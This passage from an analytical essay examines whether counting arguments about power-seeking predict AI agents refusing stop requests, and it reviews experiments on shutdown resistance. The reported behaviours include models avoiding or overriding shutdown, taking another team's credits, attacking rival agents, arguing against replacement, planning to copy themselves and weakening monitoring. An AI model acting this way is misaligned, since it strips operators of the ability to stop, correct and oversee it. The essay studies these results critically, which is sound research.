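If no state recurs, V cannot exceed 1, because the agent visits each state at most once and discounting can only reduce the weight of that visit. So no γ below 1 satisfies Krakovna and Kramar's condition. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for Off, 0.9 for configuration 1 in hour 50, and 0 for everything else. Swapping the two positive rewards doesn't make the agent refuse, because a reward of 1 in hour 50 is worth only about 0.006.

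We can still guarantee the weaker result that at least half of the reorderings favour refusing, because configuration 1 in the first hour has V exactly equal to 1, and exchanging its reward with Off's still works if we ignore ties. For later hours, the necessary γ depends on the goal, so no single threshold covers all goals. In the example, γ must be about 0.998, but it would have to be about 0.9998 if the second reward were 0.99 instead of 0.9. If Off gave reward at every step, a single running hour would be an even worse substitute for it.

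If states are grouped into outcome classes, the number of visits can grow again. An agent can spend every hour in the class "configuration 2, at any hour", so the thresholds are the same as in the six-state server. The swap then exchanges the reward of the whole class with that of Off.

However, grouping the hours makes it harder to satisfy the assumption that the states are new. With an hour counter, every state after deployment is new, so training doesn't directly limit its reward. Even an agent that had accepted a thousand stop requests could have any goal about the next one. If we group the hours, configuration 2 after deployment belongs to the same class as configuration 2 during training, so the agent's behaviour in training limits what reward that class can have.

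Suppose training included configurations 1 and 2, and a software update adds 3 and 4. If Off is also new, we can freely swap its reward only with those of the two added configurations, so the guarantee falls from 4/5 to 2/3. If the agent has learned to accept stop requests and we put all shutdowns in one class, Off is no longer new and the theorem doesn't apply. Outcome classes therefore help only where the new outcomes differ from the training outcomes in ways that matter to the agent's goal.

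### Why Turner rejected his earlier interpretation

In his 2021 post *Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence*, Turner argued that an environment's structure often makes seeking power optimal under far more objectives than avoiding it. His May 2023 verdict, "practically irrelevant to alignment", also appears at the top of the post. He still considers its narrow technical claims correct, but he objects that it treats reward functions as goals and real policies as optimal.

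In reinforcement learning, reward usually serves to change a network. In a simple policy-gradient method, the agent tries an action, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters by

learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action | state),

where π is the probability the network gives to the action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar states, and a larger reward makes a larger change. The formula contains no reward for actions the agent didn't try. After training, the network can run without calculating any reward.

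If the maintenance agent earned reward for uptime, it might learn to value uptime or high numbers on the status page, or it might just learn to repeat commands that worked. The reward function alone doesn't determine which of these it learns. Turner and Tadepalli warned in a footnote to the 2022 paper that they used "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals.

Theorem 3.6 can still apply despite this objection, because θ can be the reward function used in training and f the resulting behaviour, whether or not the agent wants reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. But one must then show that exchanging two training rewards would change the trained agent's behaviour in the required way, and calculating the optimal policy for each reward function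 doesn't show this.

### The exchange with Richard Ngo

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection in a forum discussion with Turner. He thought that a highly intelligent agent without goals would probably develop convergent instrumental goals if trained on a random reward function, but that a randomly initialised network would more likely get stuck before it could represent goals. He also thought the idea of an optimal policy was misleading. For example, the best arrangement of human neurons for reproduction would probably include vast knowledge at birth, so we can learn little from it about how people behave.

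Turner replied that researchers often use algorithms that are proven to converge to an optimal policy. He also said that the optimal case is easier to analyse and can serve as a first step. He compared Ngo's objection to rejecting a model of a spherical cow rolling downhill because real cows aren't spheres.

Ngo answered that the proofs don't cover the networks people use, and that a simplified model can be misleading as well as inaccurate. He thought an optimal policy for a complex environment was more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, wouldn't take over the world.

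Turner then gave an argument that doesn't require an optimal agent. He couldn't predict the chess champion Garry Kasparov's opening move, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, if people can see that a goal is easier to achieve without shutting down, a more intelligent agent with that goal should see it too. Ngo responded that the goals agents learn may be distributed very differently from reward functions. Training might even tend to produce agents that follow rules and do well on most rewards without planning for consequences.

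Turner later wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that he had made a serious error by not listening. He still thought we can learn something interesting from the theorems about an agent's internal utility function over the outcomes in its plans.

Ngo's objection defeats the inference from a reward function to an optimal policy and then to a trained agent, but it weakens the argument about Kasparov less. The maintenance agent doesn't need the best policy for the whole internet to recognise that a switched-off server can't answer requests. But that argument starts from a known goal, so we can't infer from it how many trained agents will have goals that favour refusing.

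### Could training easily have produced the reordered goals?

Thorstad argues that most reorderings of an agent's values could not easily have come about. In his example, he can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If the two values were swapped, he would prefer to rob her, but slightly different genes or a different upbringing wouldn't easily have given him that preference.

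When Thorstad adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 to the options, helping is best in only 6 of the 24 reorderings, and a crime is best in the other 18. But having more crimes to choose from does not make him more likely to commit one, so the higher count is no more relevant to what he will do. He expects the same of a superintelligent agent with imperfect but substantial moral learning, which could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

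The best reply is that we know little about what training produces. People know a lot about how other people's values develop, but much less about the goals a network will pursue in a situation its training never covered. If nothing we know favours one assignment of values over another, treating the reorderings as equally likely is a reasonable starting point. Turner compared this to the game Minesweeper, where the player must avoid hidden mines. Suppose that for every tile, either that tile or the one with its row and column numbers exchanged hides a mine. Then the mines can't all be in the right half of the grid, because some of these pairs lie entirely in the left half. Someone who claims that a method of choosing tiles is safe must explain why it favours tiles without mines.

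This reply gives a reason to ask for evidence of safety, but we usually know too much to count every reordering equally. Designers know which state is Off and can train the agent to accept stop requests. Suppose such training succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the ranking of the five results random. The agent then refuses with probability 0.1 × 4/5, or 8%, compared with 80% if the ranking were always random. An 8% chance could still be a serious risk across many agents, but most of the difference between the two figures comes from what we assume about training.

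The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, which had coincided with the reward throughout training. Fitting the training data was therefore not enough for it to learn the intended goal, but it also didn't act as if each new state had a random value. To predict such mistakes, we need to know which features a network tends to pick up, and we can't learn that by counting reorderings of individual states.

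### Agents that plan over a finite list of results

The counting argument still applies to a trained agent that represents a finite list of results, assigns values to them and chooses by those values, even if the world has infinitely many states that never recur and the agent sees only a small part of it. If the agent's plans distinguish Off from four ways of running the server, and it can carry out each one, then 4/5 of the ways to assign five different values favour refusing. Most reorderings of the values can still favour refusing when the agent doesn't always pick the best result, as the rules for choosing among five results showed.

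The count should include only the results the agent knows how to bring about. If it has learned to maintain only configurations 1 and 2, the share is 2/3. If it doesn't know that it can refuse, we can't infer its answer from the count. If it expects some plans to fail, it is comparing lotteries, so counting results is no longer enough.

Even where these conditions hold, we can use 4/5 to predict how often trained agents will refuse only if training is equally likely to make each result the agent's favourite. We can predict more when we know the agent's goal. An agent that values a working website, understands that accepting will end it and has no competing values will refuse if it can, and we can predict this without counting results.

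Some agents may have no such list. A network that has learned to imitate operators who accept every stop request might accept without comparing results. If reordering the values of the results didn't change its answer, it would not be retargetable in the sense the theorem requires.

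## Testing the prediction on software agents that run for a long time

As Thorstad explains the counting argument, agents avoid states they can never leave because entering one rules out other options. The argument makes the testable prediction that when agents with varied goals choose among a list of results, they should refuse a stop request more often if it would rule out a larger number of lasting results.

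### A test that varies the number of outcomes

Suppose many copies of the maintenance agent have run for a month, with the same history and unfinished work, and each then receives a stop request. Stopping always leads to Off. The experimenters vary the number m of configurations an agent could maintain if it refused, and they give each copy a random ranking of the m+1 outcomes, which are Off and the m configurations. Agents that act on their rankings should refuse in m/(m+1) of the runs, which is 50% for one configuration, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine.

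A match with the predicted fractions would show that agents pursue the rankings they are given, even when this means refusing to stop. It would not show which goals agents acquire in training, because the fractions result from the experimenters' random draw of rankings. To learn about those goals, the experimenters would have to leave the ranking open or train separate agents on different rewards. They could then no longer predict exact fractions, but refusals should still rise with m, or stay level if hardly any agent likes the added configurations best. This is because an agent that picks the best available result never switches from refusing to accepting when it gains another way to keep running.

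The effect of m should also be larger when more of the agent's effective horizon lies ahead, because an agent that expects to be replaced tomorrow loses little by stopping today.

Agents can also refuse for reasons unrelated to the count, and the test has to tell these apart.

| Change to the test | If agents keep options open | If agents want to finish the task | If agents imitate texts about survival | If agents misread instructions |
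|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rules out more outcomes | More refusals | No change | No change | No change |
| The task is already finished | Refusals continue | Refusals stop | Refusals can continue | Refusals stop if no instructions conflict |
| The request mentions death | No change | No change | More refusals | No change |
| A clear rule puts stop requests first | Fewer refusals if obedience matters more | Fewer refusals if obedience matters more | Hard to predict | Refusals stop |

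### POWER in gridworlds

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) notes that researchers have measured power-seeking in the theorems' sense only in gridworlds, and that nobody knows whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Edouard Harris and others at Gladstone AI made the gridworld measurements in 2022, computing POWER for an agent that can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put at each step. They drew each cell's reward at random between 0 and 1 and calculated optimal policies.

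On a 3 × 3 grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. For a very short-sighted agent, the values are 5/6 and 3/4, because the agent can choose among five next cells from the centre but only three from a corner. In a maze experiment, the discount factor γ ranged from 0.01 to 0.99. At 0.01, all junctions had about the same POWER, corridors had less and dead ends had the least. At 0.99, a few central cells had the most. From one of these, the agent can reach any cell in at most seven steps, while another junction with as many exits is at least ten steps from the far corner. A 220-cell grid showed the same pattern at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

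The colours on these maps show only relative differences at each discount rate. The agent can reach every cell from every other and stay there, so in the farsighted limit POWER is the same everywhere, at 9/10 in the grid of nine cells. The concentration at γ = 0.99 therefore comes from travel time, not from permanently lost options. These worlds are small and recurrent, with no shutdown, and the agent follows a calculated policy. The maps illustrate the definition of POWER well, but we can't infer from them whether a trained agent would refuse to stop.

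*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) applies a related measure, the influence of an agent's actions on its future, to language model agents. In a 4 × 4 grid with four to seven boxes, this influence was greater when the agent had an open route than when immovable boxes enclosed it, and greater still when it could push the boxes. The comparison varies what the agent can reach, but the experimenters told every agent to reach a given goal, and no agent had a choice about shutting down.

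### Do agents refuse because they misread their instructions?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the most capable models avoided the shutdown in most runs. Explicitly telling the models to allow the shutdown nearly ended this behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but not in Grok 4.

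Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar environment, in which the company's interpretability team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Condition | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, with directions on how to comply | 100% |
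| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown request comes after the problems are finished | 100% |

The team counted every other action as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate does not mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs.

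Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the refusals better than a survival drive does, though the results leave room for a mild preference for staying on. The results are strong evidence against a drive that overrides clear instructions in this environment. They don't establish whether the model misread its instructions or wanted to finish the task, because a model may see that shutdown would prevent it from finishing and still comply once it knows which instruction matters more. The team did not vary the number of outcomes that shutdown ruled out. The model's written reasoning also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance instruction, and in 89% of the smaller set of non-compliant runs with an instruction to comply.

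Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much from Palisade's results: nothing in the task could cause significant harm, the results come from one study of one task, the problem lies largely with one model, and clearer instructions removed it elsewhere. The third reason holds only for the runs with an explicit instruction, since several models resisted without one. The other three are good reasons not to extrapolate to catastrophes, but they don't explain why the models resisted.

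### Stop requests during ordinary work

An agent may also ignore a stop request because it doubts who sent it, so *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents check the request's signature. It inserts a stop request into a recorded work session and tests how a model responds. It reports 63,000 tests across seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six wordings and ten positions in each session.

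Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (programming tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions). The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Without the signature check and its accompanying instructions, Qwen's rate there rose to 47.5%. The rate for Kimi K3 rose from 3.9% to 29.1% and for Anthropic's Fable 5 from 0% to 23.0%, but the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro fell slightly, from 8.5% to 6.7%.

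Much of the apparent resistance therefore depends on whether a model can trust the request. Some distrust is useful, because a stop request may be unauthorised. Biyani and colleagues planted such requests in files and query results, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

Doubt about the request doesn't explain every failure to comply, because 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the request. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses gave priority to the task. Agents failed to comply least often when the message said the task had been cancelled. This was true in all three datasets and also suggests that unfinished work matters. This comparison is stronger evidence than the agents' stated reasons, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

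If work on a task narrows an agent's options, the counting argument predicts fewer refusals late in a session. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% near the middle and ended at 1.9%. Neither pattern tests the counting argument, because position in a transcript is a poor guide to how many outcomes remain. The experiment also covers only goals stated in the prompt, and it blocks the agent's commands, so it cannot show what the agent would do over the following days.

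*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to the proposed design by changing one condition at a time. Ten models worked on seven tasks, such as saving a training run before a cost limit ended it. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, for example overriding shutdown controls or taking another team's credits. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these.

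| Change | Effect on the share of runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The approved procedure no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules about the shortcut become vague | +4.8 |
| Success becomes critical | 0.0 |
| A critical task also gets existential framing | −0.5 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

The last row is good evidence that the shortcut's usefulness matters, because permission stays the same. Vague rules have some effect, but the largest increase occurs under a clear prohibition, so misreading the rules can't be the whole explanation. Existential framing makes almost no difference, which is evidence against imitation of dramatic stories, at least in these tasks. However, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues vary only how useful the shortcut is for the assigned task. The agent keeps a training job or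 a virtual machine running, and we would expect the same results whether it wanted to finish the assigned work or to keep options open for other goals.

### Survival simulations and training text

Some experiments study survival directly. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a 30 × 30 grid where they lose energy at every step and die when it runs out. They tested eight models without telling them to survive. In one scenario, two agents had little energy and the grid had no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked.

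Adding one sentence that called the agent a player in a simulation game reduced GPT-4o's rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's at 50%. All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition, so small differences between models mean little.

In another scenario, agents had to fetch treasure, and a lethal zone sometimes blocked the way. When it did, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the refusals as self-preservation at the expense of the task. But the three models that always complied advanced only 6.7 steps on average, compared with 12.7 to 14 when the path was safe, so they seem to have usually died before reaching the treasure. Agents that stayed out of the zone may therefore have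 been no less likely to complete the task.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human writing. The effect of the game sentence fits this explanation, but they don't compare models trained on different texts. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests the effect of text more directly. After fine-tuning on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving, models argue against shutdown and replacement, citing lost context and unfinished work. In one conversation, a model playing a university help-desk assistant scored 8 out of 10 for self-preserving arguments, though it didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Training text can therefore produce the behaviour without any calculation of future options, but this doesn't show that it does so in ordinary models.

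Other studies don't separate the explanations. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) reports 570 simulations of 13 rounds each, with eleven models and different levels of resources, but it uses one default prompt throughout, so it can't distinguish a response to scarcity from a response to the prompt's wording. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) links risky behaviour under survival pressure to a self-preservation trait in the models, but that trait could come from training text or from learned planning. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes more cautiously that a model's choice to keep running in a test does not demonstrate a motive to preserve itself.

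Models sometimes protect each other as well. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers who studied this behaviour think models may be copying human instincts to protect others. Saving another model doesn't obviously give an agent more outcomes to choose from, so imitation explains this behaviour more easily than the count of outcomes does.

The longest of these experiments, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), ran six agents on the open internet, rather than in a simulation, for about twelve weeks. The agents had growing memories and budgets of real money, and an agent that exhausted its budget counted as dead. None earned enough to sustain itself on the initial $600, so the researchers began paying each a basic income of $15 a day. The first money an agent earned on its own was $5 from selling a book.

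Masumori and colleagues observed no harmful escalation, resource capture or attempts to escape containment. The agents did design a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent after its host had failed. Of the experiments discussed here, this one has the environment closest to one that never repeats. But the researchers had removed an instruction against self-preservation and told the agents they were artificial life, so we can't tell whether the agents' efforts to persist came from these instructions, from imitation or from an interest in keeping options open. The researchers could halt any agent, but they did not test how agents responded to stop requests.

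### Why a single incident settles little

Suppose an agent in ordinary use takes a routine instruction as permission to weaken the monitoring that its operator relies on. The agent may have misread the instruction or been trying too hard to finish its work.

Weaker monitoring could also leave the agent freer to pursue other goals. The operator can't tell which explanation is right without a matched case that differs in only one condition.

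### Adding the missing comparison

None of these experiments varies how many lasting outcomes a stop request would rule out. Biyani and colleagues' method of replaying recorded sessions could be adapted to do this. Each model would receive the same history and stop request, with one, two, four or nine configurations available if it continued. Separate runs would place the request after the task was finished, so that unfinished work could not explain a refusal.

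If agents refused at the predicted rates, about 170 independent runs per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two configurations and four at the 5% significance level. The low refusal rates in recent tests make the comparison harder. If only 5% of agents weigh the outcomes at all and the rest always accept, the predicted refusal rates are 3.3% for two configurations and 4% for four, and detecting the difference takes about 12,500 runs per condition. Comparing one configuration with nine takes about 1,300 runs per condition, because the predicted rates are 2.5% and 4.5%. Repeated tests on the same session are not independent, so a real experiment would need more runs.
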